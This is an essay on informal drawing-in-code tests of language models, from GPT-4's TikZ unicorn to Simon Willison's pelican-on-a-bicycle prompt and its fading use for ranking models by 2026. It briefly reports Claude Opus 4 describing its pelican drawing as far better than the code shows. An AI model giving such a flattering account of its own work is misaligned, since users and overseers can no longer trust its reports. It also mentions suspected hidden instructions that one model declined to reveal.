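# Karpathy's Middle-earth test as a successor to the pelican-on-a-bicycle test

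## Drawing in code as a test: the GPT-4 unicorn of 2023

Since 2023, people who want a quick impression of a new language model have asked it to draw something odd in code. The model writes a short program or a list of shapes, other software turns that text into a picture, and people judge the picture by eye, with no fixed scoring rule. In 2023 the subject was a unicorn. From October 2024 it was often a pelican riding a bicycle, a prompt from the software developer Simon Willison. In August 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, gave a model the much larger job of making a 3D scene from the opening of *The Lord of the Rings*. The label "Middle-earth test" comes from The Decoder's headline *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, not from Karpathy.

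These informal tests, or vibe tests, all raise the question of what an outsider can learn about a model from one picture it has written as code. The outsider sees the prompt and the result but knows nothing about how the company trained the model. A good picture may come from skill at arranging shapes, a near copy in the training data, or one lucky try.

### How a model draws without looking

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. It produces them one at a time, each based on the text so far. To draw, it has to write the picture as text, usually in SVG, a format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates. Web browsers can display SVG files.

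Willison, posting as simonw (2025), shared a transcript containing the SVG that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote for the pelican prompt. The canvas is 400 units wide and 300 high, and positions are measured from the top left corner, so a larger second number means lower down. The rear wheel is a circle with its centre at (120, 220) and a radius of 35. One tube of the frame is a line from (120, 220) to (180, 160). The tube meets the wheel's axle only because the file uses the same coordinates for both. If the model had started the tube at (150, 220), the file would still have been valid, but the tube would have begun 30 units to the right of the axle. A second tube runs from (180, 160) to (260, 220), the centre of the front wheel, so it also meets the axle there.

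Other parts of the same drawing fail. The chainring is a circle at (180, 190) with a radius of 15, but the nearest tube passes about 21 units from its centre, so the chainring hangs in the air below the frame. The bird's feet do reach the pedals, but its body hides the saddle completely, because the body is a large opaque ellipse that comes later in the file and SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones. The pelican also faces backwards, with its beak pointing left towards the rear wheel while the handlebars are on the right.

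Below the code, the model described the pelican as sitting on the seat with its feet on the pedals and a wing on the handlebars. A reader who trusted that description would miss most of the drawing's faults. The AI Weirdness blog post *Chatbot, draw!* reports the same habit in earlier chatbots, whose SVG code mostly worked but whose pictures fell short of their descriptions.

Claude Opus 4 wrote its file in one pass and could not see the result. Later tests often add an agent harness, the software around a model that lets it run code, read files, take screenshots and try again. A harness gives the model a chance to catch a bird that faces the wrong way. The first famous case, GPT-4's unicorn of 2023, had no harness.

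### The unicorn

In the autumn of 2022 a small group at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, got early access to GPT-4 under a confidentiality agreement. The group wanted to know whether GPT-4 could reason or only produce plausible text, and did not trust existing benchmarks to settle the question. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the study, gave two reasons on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023).

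The first is contamination, the presence of a test's answers, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. Google had put an identifying code in BIG-bench, a large suite of tests, to detect such leaks, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck concluded that the training data included the whole suite. The evidence doesn't quite prove this, since the data could have included the code without every question, but the worry was reasonable. His other reason was that GPT-4 passed the benchmarks too easily. A test has reached saturation when strong models all score so similarly that it no longer ranks them.

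So the group made up tasks they believed nobody had put online. One was to find a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The unicorn came from Bubeck, who woke one night wondering whether a model trained on words could draw. He told the radio programme This American Life, in the episode *Greetings, People Of Earth*, that he got up and asked GPT-4 for a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. He copied the code into a compiler by hand. The picture had an oval body, four rectangles for legs with small squares as hooves, a mane, and an oval head with a tiny yellow triangle on top. The programme's reporter, David Kestenbaum, thought the drawing was bad but unmistakably a unicorn.

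Bubeck and 13 colleagues published their experiments in March 2023 in a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. It includes three unicorns that GPT-4 drew from the same prompt at roughly equal intervals over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model. Each unicorn is more elaborate than the one before, which Bubeck and his colleagues took as a sign of progress. This is probably the first use of a silly drawing to compare versions of a model. With only one picture per version, chance could account for some of the difference.

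Ece Kamar, another of the Microsoft researchers, suspected at first that GPT-4 had memorised a pink unicorn. In the follow-up experiment, the researchers took the code GPT-4 had written, deleted the part that drew the horn, and turned the animal to face the other way. They gave the altered code to a new session, explained that it was meant to draw a unicorn, and asked for the missing horn. GPT-4 put it on the head. A memorised picture would have been little help, because the head was no longer in its original position. The model had to work out from the code which shape was the head and then write coordinates that fitted it.

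The result's relevance to drawing is less clear, because the altered code already gave a position for every part of the animal, and GPT-4 had only to find one part and place a triangle on it.

Bubeck went much further, concluding that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn and "really understood something". He told Microsoft Research that the drawing was abstract, with "all the bits and pieces of what makes a unicorn". He relied heavily on the claim that no TikZ unicorn existed online. He was "pretty sure" of this at the time, and said that further experiments had confirmed it. The paper as a whole presented GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do whatever a human mind can.

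Much of the surprise came from the belief that GPT-4 had been trained without pictures. The paper stresses that the version tested was not multimodal, meaning it could not handle images, and The Decoder likewise describes the GPT-4 of that time as trained on text alone. The lack of pictures matters less than it may seem, because text scraped from the internet includes a lot of drawing code, often with comments naming each part, and countless descriptions of unicorns. A model can learn from this text that a horn belongs on a head, and roughly how people place ellipses to make an animal. Only OpenAI could say how much of this material was in GPT-4's training data.

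### What critics answered

Within a day or so of the paper, the scientist and author Gary Marcus raised the objection that bears most directly on the unicorn. He wrote in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall* that nobody could seriously test the paper's central claim, because outside scientists had no access to the training data. He added, citing the computer scientist Ernie Davis, that OpenAI had begun to feed users' experiments back into training. If so, even a prompt that was new in 2022 would not stay new for long. Bubeck's case depended on TikZ unicorns being absent from the data, and as evidence he could offer only his own confidence and some experiments on the model's behaviour.

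Nor could anyone repeat the test on the same model. A New York Times story, which also ran as Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, reported that the researchers had used an early version, before OpenAI tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and that Microsoft itself described the public version as less powerful. A stranger who got a worse unicorn from the public GPT-4 had therefore refuted nothing. (The question is now closed for practical purposes: OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its programming interface in October 2026.)

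Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University complained in the same story that companies were using the form of a research paper for publicity, and noted that the authors called their own approach subjective and informal. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said that people, including experts, anthropomorphise any complicated machine. Her remark fits the reactions to the unicorn fairly well. Kestenbaum said on air that looking at the drawing felt like seeing inside the model's head, and Bubeck spoke of seeing "another type of intelligence". A crude picture with the right parts invites that response because it looks like a child's drawing, which does reflect the child's idea of the animal.

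Sap and Gopnik objected to inferring general intelligence from behaviour, and one can accept their objection and still find the horn experiment informative. Marcus's point is more serious because it applies to the drawing itself. Researchers can address it by changing the task so that recall no longer helps and seeing how far performance falls.

### Separating recall, layout and code

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this a few months later with the public GPT-4. They asked for drawings of everyday objects in Processing, a programming language for graphics, first upright and then upside down or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. They banned the built-in rotation command. To check that the model had understood the instruction, they also asked for a straight line at the top of the canvas, which should change position when the picture is turned.

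A program that has worked out where the parts of a unicorn go can turn it upside down with simple arithmetic, by changing every vertical coordinate *y* to *H* − *y* on a canvas of height *H*. In the examples that Wu and colleagues print, GPT-4 moved the line correctly but did not transform the house and the penguin as instructed, and it struggled to draw a recognisable cake or unicorn. With the older GPT-3.5, the share of programs that ran fell from 99% for upright objects to 62% for upside-down ones.

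A good part of GPT-4's drawing skill therefore depended on objects being the usual way up, as one would expect if it leaned on common patterns in its training data. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and recitation as ends of a continuum, and they do not conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. Across their 11 kinds of task, models that did better on the ordinary version mostly did better on the altered one too. They also grant that people might do worse on the unfamiliar versions if short of time.

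This result differs from the horn experiment, where GPT-4 coped well with a unicorn that faced the other way. There, the researchers had turned the unicorn themselves and the prompt contained the new coordinates, whereas Wu and colleagues required GPT-4 to produce them. Reading positions from existing code and composing a new arrangement seem to be different skills, and GPT-4 was better at the first.

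Experiments from August 2026 support that distinction. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) start from the GPT-4 unicorn and argue that we cannot tell from a single picture why it is good or bad. A poor picture may mean that the model could not plan the arrangement, or that it planned a sensible one but could not express it in code. To separate these causes, they gave eight openly available models, none of them trained on images, two kinds of task on a grid of 24 by 24 cells. In the translation task, the prompt lists every shape with its position, size and colour but does not name the subject. In the layout task, the prompt names the subject and leaves the arrangement to the model.

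All eight models were nearly perfect at translation, with a median overlap of 1.0 between the shapes requested and the shapes drawn. Their layout scores varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 5, one automated judge gave the best model an average of 3.57 and the worst 1.75. For these models, a bad picture mostly reflects trouble with arrangement rather than with code. The models are small, at 8 to 34 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

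The drawing language also affected the scores. The same models all scored higher when they drew the same subjects in SVG instead of the study's own made-up commands, by 0.37 points on average, even after the researchers reduced the SVG pictures to the same coarse grid. Nedungadi and colleagues suspect prior exposure, since the internet is full of SVG and contains none of their commands. This is a mild form of contamination, because familiarity with the format can raise the score even if no picture of the particular subject has leaked. Bubeck's choice of TikZ, an odd language for drawing animals, therefore has some merit as test design.

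In their last experiment, the researchers stopped two of the models partway through a drawing and appended the next shape the model had written, either unchanged or with its coordinates edited to place it in a part of the canvas that the original drawing left empty. One model went on drawing in 43.8% of cases after an unchanged shape and in 84.6% after a displaced one. For the other model, the figures were 2.5% and 41.2%. Only digits in the code had changed, so both models must have been responding to the shapes' positions. Before they began to write, their internal activity held only a rough layout of the kind any model would infer from the prompt, and no trace of the particular picture to come. This is how the joints in Willison's bicycle could come out right while the pelican faced backwards. A model can copy a tube's end point from a wheel a few lines up, but it has to consider the whole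 picture to decide which way the bird should face.

The study also shows how unreliable judgement by eye can be. Two people compared the same 350 pairs of pictures and agreed on 70.6% of them. Someone judging a single unicorn alone relies on one sample and their own opinion.

Some people who took up the unicorn test dealt with the sampling problem by repeating it. For *GPT Unicorn*, the developer adamkdean had GPT-4 draw a new unicorn in SVG every day to see whether the model changed over time. brsolo's *Unicorn-Test* collects TikZ unicorns from openly available models, always using the prompt "Draw a unicorn in TikZ" and ignoring whatever else the model writes. In the project's description, brsolo concedes that this is not a good test and was never meant to be one, but suggests that it might still be better than the alternatives because it is too silly for anyone to game on purpose.

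## The pelican test from October 2024 to the end of 2025

On 25 October 2024 Simon Willison gave 16 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same one-line prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He used a short script that calls LLM, his command-line tool for sending prompts to models. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) gave two reasons for the subject. He likes pelicans, and he was pretty sure that no SVG files of a pelican on a bicycle existed yet that a model could have had in its training data. Bubeck gave the second reason for his TikZ unicorn too, but it is a little weaker here because plenty of SVG bicycles and SVG birds exist separately and only the combination was new.

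Most of the early drawings had the right parts in the wrong arrangement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle. Its bird was a grey oval with a circle for a head, a beak like a yellow banana, and legs dangling from the bottom of its body. In the social media post *I spun up a new LLM benchmark*, Willison (2024) wrote that both Llama models "did terribly". He gave the prize for "weird charm" to Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, a small Google model whose bird did not really look like a pelican. He later said that he had meant the whole test as a joke.

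### Why the subject is hard

Most people cannot draw a bicycle from memory either. Willison (2025), in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, told a conference audience that most of them would fail because they would not remember how the triangles of the frame fit together. In an ordinary frame, one tube runs from the saddle down to the pedals. Behind it, a triangle of tubes holds the rear axle. In front, two more tubes lead to a short tube below the handlebars, and the fork that holds the front wheel turns inside that short tube. If the frame were also joined to the front axle, the rider could not steer. Claude Opus 4's bicycle has this fault, because its frame meets the front axle in a neat joint.

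Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about how well people draw bicycles compared with models. ben_w pointed to Velocipedia, Gianluca Gimini's collection of bicycles as ordinary people imagine them, many of which could not work. Retric searched the same collection for bicycles with pedals and a chain that drives one of the wheels, quickly found a dozen, and concluded that people still beat the models. Retric also argued that people can judge their own drawings and improve with practice, which a model answering in one pass has no chance to do.

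Knowing how to draw a bicycle isn't enough to draw a pelican riding one, because a pelican has short legs and an enormous bill. A model has to stretch the legs, move the pedals or alter the drawing in some other way, and few existing pictures show how. Willison thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet had found a solution in February 2025 by putting one bicycle on top of another, but at least one other viewer thought the second bicycle was a failed attempt at pedals.

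The code sometimes settles such questions, because models tend to label the parts in comments. When Willison (2025) tried Mistral Small 3.2, a 15 GB model that runs on a laptop, it drew a small orange rectangle with a red dot in it. Only the comment above it in the code, "Basket with fish", showed what the shape was meant to be.

He also showed finished drawings to the models that had made them, as images without the code or the original prompt. Mistral Small 3.2 described a duck hanging from a hook. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, described a "bird-like creature" resembling a duck or a chick. Gemma 3n, a small Google model, described its pelican as a diagram of a molecule. Models describe their drawings more favorably when told what they were supposed to draw. The answers given without the prompt are a doubtful measure of the drawings, since a model may be bad at reading images, and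 Willison could make out the frame and wheels in Gemma 3n's drawing.

### The ranking of June 2025

By June 2025, Willison had too many pelican drawings to compare by hand. He was preparing a keynote for the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco, which he published on his blog as *The last six months in LLMs, illustrated by pelicans on bicycles*. He had counted 30 significant model releases in those six months and was losing trust in the public leaderboards meant to identify the good ones.

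So he made his own leaderboard. Claude wrote him a web page that displays two drawings side by side, and his screenshot tool turned each pairing into one image. He then sent every image to GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and asked it to pick the better illustration of a pelican riding a bicycle and give a reason. The model judged 560 pairings of 34 drawings, one short of every possible pair, at a total cost of 18 cents. In the talk he gave the numbers as 500 pairings and 30 drawings.

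To turn the verdicts into a ranking he used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If drawings A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the formula expects A to win with probability

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

After a win, A gains *K*(1 − *E*) points and B loses as many. The constant *K* sets how far ratings can move after a match. With *K* = 32, a win against an equally rated drawing is worth 16 points, and a win against one rated 400 points lower is worth about 3. The system suits chess, where players improve and do not all meet each other. Here the drawings did not change and nearly every pair met once, so counting wins would have given much the same order, and the sequence of the matches would not have affected the result.

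Google's Gemini Pro models ranked highest. Willison thought the judge's choices were pretty good. A month earlier, Willison (2025) had himself called the pelican from the 6 May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the best he had seen. He showed the match between the best and worst drawings on a slide but did not name the loser aloud. It is mildly reassuring that a judge from OpenAI ranked Google first, because any preference it had for drawings by OpenAI models did not decide the top places.

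In his review of the year, Willison (2025) wrote that, to his surprise, models that drew better pelicans also seemed to be better overall. He noticed this only while preparing the talk and had no explanation for it. He gave no correlation coefficient, so the claim rests on his impression. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the pattern. In July 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 70 points on its index of overall ability, level with OpenAI's o3 and behind only Grok 4 at 73.

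Other models from the same talk fit less well. Willison considered Llama 3.3 70B the most exciting release of December 2024 because it had roughly GPT-4's abilities and ran on his three-year-old laptop, but it drew an unimpressive pelican. OpenAI's o1-pro was one of the company's strongest models, but it drew "a bit of a crap pelican" that cost him 88 cents. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a much better one for about 4.5 cents.

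I expect almost any test would show some correlation across such a mixed group, which ranged from models that run on a laptop to the largest commercial ones. A test can separate the strong models from the weak ones and still be no use for ranking the best five.

Chance also affects the results, because Willison had only one drawing per model. The 560 comparisons all reuse the same 34 drawings, so they can average out inconsistent judging but not the luck in each drawing. Suppose the quality of each model's pelicans is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and model A's average is σ higher than model B's. With one drawing each, A produces the better one only about 76% of the time. With ten each, A has the higher average about 99% of the time. Most drawings cost under a cent, so ten per model would have been affordable.

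The drawing also depends on a model's settings and on which version of it is run. Willison tried a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning, a feature that lets some models work through a problem before answering. With reasoning on, the bicycle had spokes like a spider's web and the pelican was "goofy but recognizable". With it off, the frame had too many tubes running the wrong way and the bird was yellow and misshapen. The better drawing used 10,391 extra tokens of reasoning and cost about 61 times as much. He also ran two versions of Gemma 3n that differed in how much the numbers inside the model had been compressed. The 7.5 GB version drew something like a grey pig floating over a rail cart, and the 15 GB version drew a passable white pelican on a wavy bicycle. Each of these comparisons again rests on single drawings.

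The conference organiser's page on the talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, describes the leaderboard as a lightweight evaluation whose conclusions depend on the task, the judge and the comparisons. That seems right to me, because the leaderboard ranked 34 pictures using one cheap model as the judge, and anyone can look at the pictures and disagree with the ranking.

### How the test spread

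Karpathy was using the pelican prompt well before he proposed the Middle-earth test. In February 2025, while running his education company Eureka Labs, he spent about two hours trying xAI's new Grok 3 and included the pelican among his test prompts. He concluded that Grok 3 with reasoning was around the level of o1-pro and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model. At the time Grok 3 led every category of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Willison (2025) was delighted to see his prompt in Karpathy's tests and called Grok 3's pelicans "pretty good", but slightly preferred those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

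Low cost probably helped the test spread. The prompt is 11 tokens for most models, and a long answer is about 1,200. In the Hacker News exchange, Willison linked to his price calculator, which priced a drawing of that length at 0.0168 cents for Amazon's Nova Micro and 1.2 cents for GPT-4o. The test also requires no software beyond a browser, and the result fits in a social media post.

A pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in Google's I/O keynote in May 2025. Willison talked about the test in a launch video for GPT-5 that OpenAI filmed at its headquarters in August, and Anthropic mentioned it in an interpretability paper in October. This publicity added to the suspicion that laboratories would train their models for the test. By the end of the year, Willison had tagged 89 posts with it. He had also tried it in other media, for example by having an OpenAI agent use the mouse to draw the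 pelican in MacPaint on an emulated old Macintosh.

### The pelican in three dimensions

In November 2025 people began to change the test. A user called beetle_b replaced SVG with POV-Ray, a program that reads a text description of solid objects, lights and a camera, and computes the picture by tracing rays of light. The prompt was "Write a POV-Ray file that shows a pelican riding on a bicycle."

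This was harder. Most models wrote files that POV-Ray could not read, and beetle_b pasted the error message back into the chat so that the model could try to fix the file. In *Pelican on a Bike*, Willison (2025) guessed that the training data contain fewer examples of POV-Ray than of SVG. His guess is plausible because the small models in *Autoregressive Mosaics* also drew better in SVG than in an unfamiliar language.

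The third dimension adds difficulties. In POV-Ray, a ring lies flat until it is rotated, so a model that omits the rotation produces a bicycle with its wheels on their sides. Several models set the wheels at the wrong angle. A model can also place the wheels too low, since a wheel centred at ground level is half underground. Willison got roughly this result from GPT-5 Codex Mini, a small coding model, and wrote, "It's rubbish". The image showed two overlapping, half-buried tyres, a red triangle for a frame, and a white ball with a tiny beak for the pelican.

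He thought GPT-5 had done best. Its bicycle was misshapen but had most of the right pieces, and the bird's legs reached the pedals. An egg floated in the front wheel. Claude Opus 4's bird stood on top of a bicycle with a square frame, and it too had an egg floating in front of it. The eggs were probably the pelicans' pouches, which the models had made as separate solids and failed to attach to the beaks. An oval that overlaps the beak can pass for part of it in a flat drawing, but in a 3D scene it also has to be at the right depth.

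The repairs make the results harder to compare. GPT-5 Codex Mini's file did not work at first, and Willison had to pass it through Claude Sonnet 4.5 a couple of times to get a picture. The buried wheels may therefore be partly due to Sonnet's repairs. A fair comparison would have to set the number of repairs and specify who makes them.

### Letting the model look

Robert Glaser (2025), in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, kept Willison's prompt and added instructions to convert the SVG to an image, look at the image, improve the drawing, and repeat until satisfied. The models had access to files and a command line, and Glaser supplied Chrome's developer tools so that they would all view their drawings through the same converter. He gave no advice on what to improve because he wanted to see what the models would choose to fix.

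He compared the first and last drawing from each run. Effort here means the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Iterations | Main changes, according to Glaser |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 3 | More spokes, clouds, a smile; an attempt to move the legs and pedals |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 3 | A glow around the sun; bicycle still broken |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | A chain, more spokes, better proportions, arms on the handlebars |
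| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | Cleaner curves, shadows, better spokes; same composition |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | Proper legs and feet |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 5 | Better proportions and clearer shapes; same composition |
| GPT-5-Codex, medium effort | 5 | Further layers on an already confused pile of pelican parts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | New pose, new orientation of the bicycle, new arrangement |

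Most models added details but kept the basic arrangement of the first draft. Opus, whose result was the most praised, added a chain that looked functional, but also decorations such as a water bottle and a basket of fish. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, thought a red line on the bird's head made it look more like a chicken. He had run a similar experiment before the launch of GPT-5 and was surprised by how little it helped.

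One possible reason is that editing a file is easier than composing a new picture, as it was for GPT-4 with the hornless unicorn. A model can add spokes by changing a few lines, but turning the bird around means rewriting most of the file, and a model that stops once it judges the drawing good enough may never attempt that. Glaser concluded that judging one's own drawing is a separate skill from drawing well on the first try.

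In the Hacker News thread *Agentic pelican on a bicycle*, the commenter davesque objected that Glaser mentioned only one run per model, so the style of each result could be somewhat random. This weakens the comparisons between models, especially the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rethinks its composition. The broader finding is better supported, since nearly all the runs showed the same pattern and Willison had seen it independently.

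Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did more with the loop. In a follow-up, Glaser called it the clear winner after it went through ten versions. According to the model's own log, it tried to add a helmet in the seventh version, found the helmet missing from the code, and put it in the eighth. It also added motion lines in the sixth version, some of them wrong, and got them right only in the tenth. The loop caught these errors, but the model had introduced them itself while embellishing the picture.

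### A stricter prompt

Willison got early access to Gemini 3 Pro and ran his usual prompt at both of the model's reasoning settings. At the low setting, the pelican wore a hat, labeled in a code comment as an optional fun detail. At the high setting, he found it "genuinely an excellent pelican" and said the bicycle frame was at least the correct shape. He decided the test was becoming too basic.

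Willison (2025) published a second version of the prompt on 18 November 2025 in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription and a new pelican*. It specifies a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, with a large pouch and clearly indicated feathers. The bicycle must have spokes and a correctly shaped frame, and the bird must clearly be pedalling. A viewer can check most of these requirements one at a time, so the drawing's charm has less influence on their judgement. The prompt names the breeding plumage without describing it, so the model has to supply the details.

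All three models Willison tried failed on that point. He noted that the California brown pelican is not brown, and that none of their drawings seemed to reflect this. The mistake is informative about the models but doesn't help rank them, because all three made it. Willison said little else about the drawings, writing that GPT-5.1 drew a "dumpy little fellow" and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 "didn't do quite as well".

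That verdict on Sonnet agrees with some other tests but not all. In the results Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, Sonnet came last of the three models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 13.7% against 26.5% for GPT-5.1 and 37.5% for Gemini. It came first on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software bugs, with 77.2%, about a point ahead of both. The pelican verdict is closer to the first result, which is perhaps surprising because models draw the pelican by writing code.

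Willison did not turn his new demands into a score, and his judgements still changed. Six weeks after praising Gemini 3 Pro's pelican, he wrote that even the most advanced models' pelicans "still suck" and named an older one from GPT-5 as his favourite. The longer prompt did not replace the original, which Willison (2026) was still using in a talk at PyCon US 2026, where it let him compare new drawings with more than a year of old ones.

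## 2026: does the pelican still separate strong models?

In 2026 people made three complaints about the pelican test, often without distinguishing them: models now draw the pelican well, the drawings no longer rank models, and laboratories train for the prompt. Any one of these can be true without the others. A laboratory could train for pelicans and still get bad ones, and the test could stop ranking models while most drawings still have something wrong with them. Each complaint also requires different evidence. Looking at the drawings is enough to judge their quality. Checking whether they still rank models requires another measure of the models, and checking whether laboratories train for the prompt requires drawings of subjects that no laboratory had a reason to train for.

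### The link with general ability breaks

On 16 April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) ran his pelican prompt on both, using a compressed 20.9 GB copy of Qwen on his MacBook. Qwen's bicycle had a correctly shaped frame. Opus got the frame entirely wrong, and its pelican was looking behind itself. Willison gave Opus a second try at its highest reasoning setting, and it got the frame wrong in a different way.

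Willison very much doubted that a compressed laptop model was more useful than Anthropic's newest commercial one, so he concluded that a model's pelican drawings were no longer even loosely connected to its usefulness. A month later at PyCon US, he took the result to show that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark" (Willison, 2026, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*).

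One upset is weak evidence for that, given how much chance affects single drawings. Willison had more evidence by 16 July, two weeks before Karpathy wrote that models were starting to outgrow such prompts. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reviewed a new 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In it, he wrote that the connection between pelican quality and general ability he had noticed around his June 2025 ranking was now "mostly severed". GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, but although he loved GLM, he did not think it was in Fable's class.

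A single lucky drawing by GLM-5.2 probably doesn't explain both of those wins, because the previous version, GLM-5.1, had already drawn what Willison called a very competent pelican. It had also drawn an opossum on an electric scooter, captioned "Cruising the commonwealth since dusk", and he found that other models did not come close to it. Z.ai's models seem to have been better at SVG than their general standing suggests.

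Willison also gave a reason why a model's drawing might not reflect its general ability. He argued that the most important ability in current models is using tools reliably as a conversation grows long, which the pelican does not test. In October 2024 most people used a model by asking a question and reading the reply, so a test with one prompt and one reply resembled typical use. By 2026 a model might run for hours as an agent, and two models that differ greatly at this can draw equally good birds. Willison told readers not to use pelicans to compare models.

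His later posts support him for the strongest models, though less so across the whole range. *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, which collects all his writing about the test, lists Artificial Analysis scores next to several of the drawings. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, scored 9 on the company's index and drew a "terrible pelican". Its successor scored 38 in October 2026 and drew a good one, with a great pouch and its feet on the pedals, so the test can still separate models that far apart. Among the top models, the drawings don't follow the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each, but at its highest effort setting it put both of the pelican's legs on the same side of the bicycle. Fable 5.1 and Argon got the legs right at their highest settings. We shouldn't expect one drawing to detect a two-point difference,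 but people choosing between the best models usually face differences about that small.

Comparisons between models from one company are more reliable. On 4 September, in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with the three GPT-5.6 models at every effort level. All of Astra's pelicans beat the best one from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still plainly a bunch of abstract shapes. Google's Gemini 4 models also came out in a sensible order in November. Willison liked Carbon's pelicans best, then Neon's, then Hydrogen's, and Google's published index scores were 60, 61 and 54 respectively.

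Z.ai's pelicans changed style abruptly between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and in November Willison described the one from GLM-5.4 as "not great to be honest". If GLM-5.2 drew a better pelican than Fable 5 in July, Z.ai's models seem to have got worse at drawing them while the company was presenting each release as an advance. But Willison's standards had probably risen by November.

### What Willison still gets from it

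He kept running the prompt anyway. In the July post he called it a "hello world" exercise, after the first program people write in a new programming language. If he can show a pelican, he has at least managed to run the model. With the small models on his laptop, he also still can't be sure that the output will be valid SVG with the parts in roughly sensible places.

Willison learned more from the numbers that came with Kimi K3's drawing than from the picture. K3 wrote 16,658 tokens, of which 13,241 were reasoning, and the pelican cost 25 cents. At that point the model had only one effort level, "max". Moonshot also billed him for 95 input tokens, although OpenAI's models count the same prompt as 10. When he sent just the word "hi", the count was 86. Both figures leave about 85 tokens unaccounted for, so he suspected that hidden instructions of that length precede every prompt. K3 refused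 to reveal them. In the September grid, the input count was 16 tokens for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna but 26 for Sol and Terra, so Willison wondered whether Astra and Luna were more closely related than OpenAI had disclosed.

The drawings can also identify a model. In November Claire Vo, who runs the product-planning tool ChatPRD, described many people abusing its free trials, often to resell the AI usage. Pelicans on bicycles were among the common prompts she saw. Willison presumes the resellers want to find out which model they have reached, because each model family has a recognisable drawing style. He has used the prompt himself to guess who made unnamed preview models. The prompt can therefore still help tell strong models apart by style, although style doesn't show which model is better.

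### The same model at five prices

By the autumn, Willison's favourite use of the test was to run one model at several levels of reasoning effort. On 1 September, he ran Fable 5.1 at all five of its levels (Willison, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*). The token counts include reasoning tokens.

| Effort | Output tokens | Time | Cost | Willison's observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
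| Low | 1,998 | 23.8 s | 10.0 cents | No visible reasoning |
| Medium | 1,977 | 23 s | 9.9 cents | No visible reasoning |
| High | 2,612 | 29.6 s | 13.1 cents | A short plan; drawing much like the cheaper two |
| Extra high | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | $1.83 | A lengthy reasoning trace |
| Max | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | $3.30 | The best pelican he had seen from an Anthropic model |

Almost all of the cost comes from tokens, at $50 per million. It changes little across the first three levels, then rises fourteenfold between high and extra high. The pelican cost 33 times as much at max as at low. For the extra money, Willison got a pelican with legs on either side of the frame, feet on the pedals, a wing on the handlebars, a blue hat and a basket with a fish in it.

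The reasoning at max gives some idea of how the model draws without seeing the picture. According to Anthropic's summary of it, Fable 5.1 calculated that a beak starting at (484, 84) would run into the dome of the planned helmet, so it made the helmet smaller. Later it found that the front fork curved backwards instead of forwards, and moved a control point to correct it. Models make these mistakes when they write each shape in one pass, but here the model found them by checking the coordinates before answering.

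Any ranking therefore depends on the settings. In Willison's November posts, for example, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's cheapest model in that series, drew a plain pelican at high effort for 3.99 cents. At extra high effort, its pelican cost 23.61 cents, and he considered it competitive with those of the more expensive Neon. Someone who compared the two models at high effort would have put Neon well ahead.

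Models can also use very different numbers of tokens at the same effort level. Playcode's *MacBook SVG Benchmark* (2026), by a company that sells an AI coding tool, has models draw a laptop at each effort level. At "high", Fable 5 used 5,383 tokens, Fable 5.1 used 17,933 and Fable 5.2 used 76,158. Some of the apparent progress between releases may come from newer models using more tokens at the same effort level.

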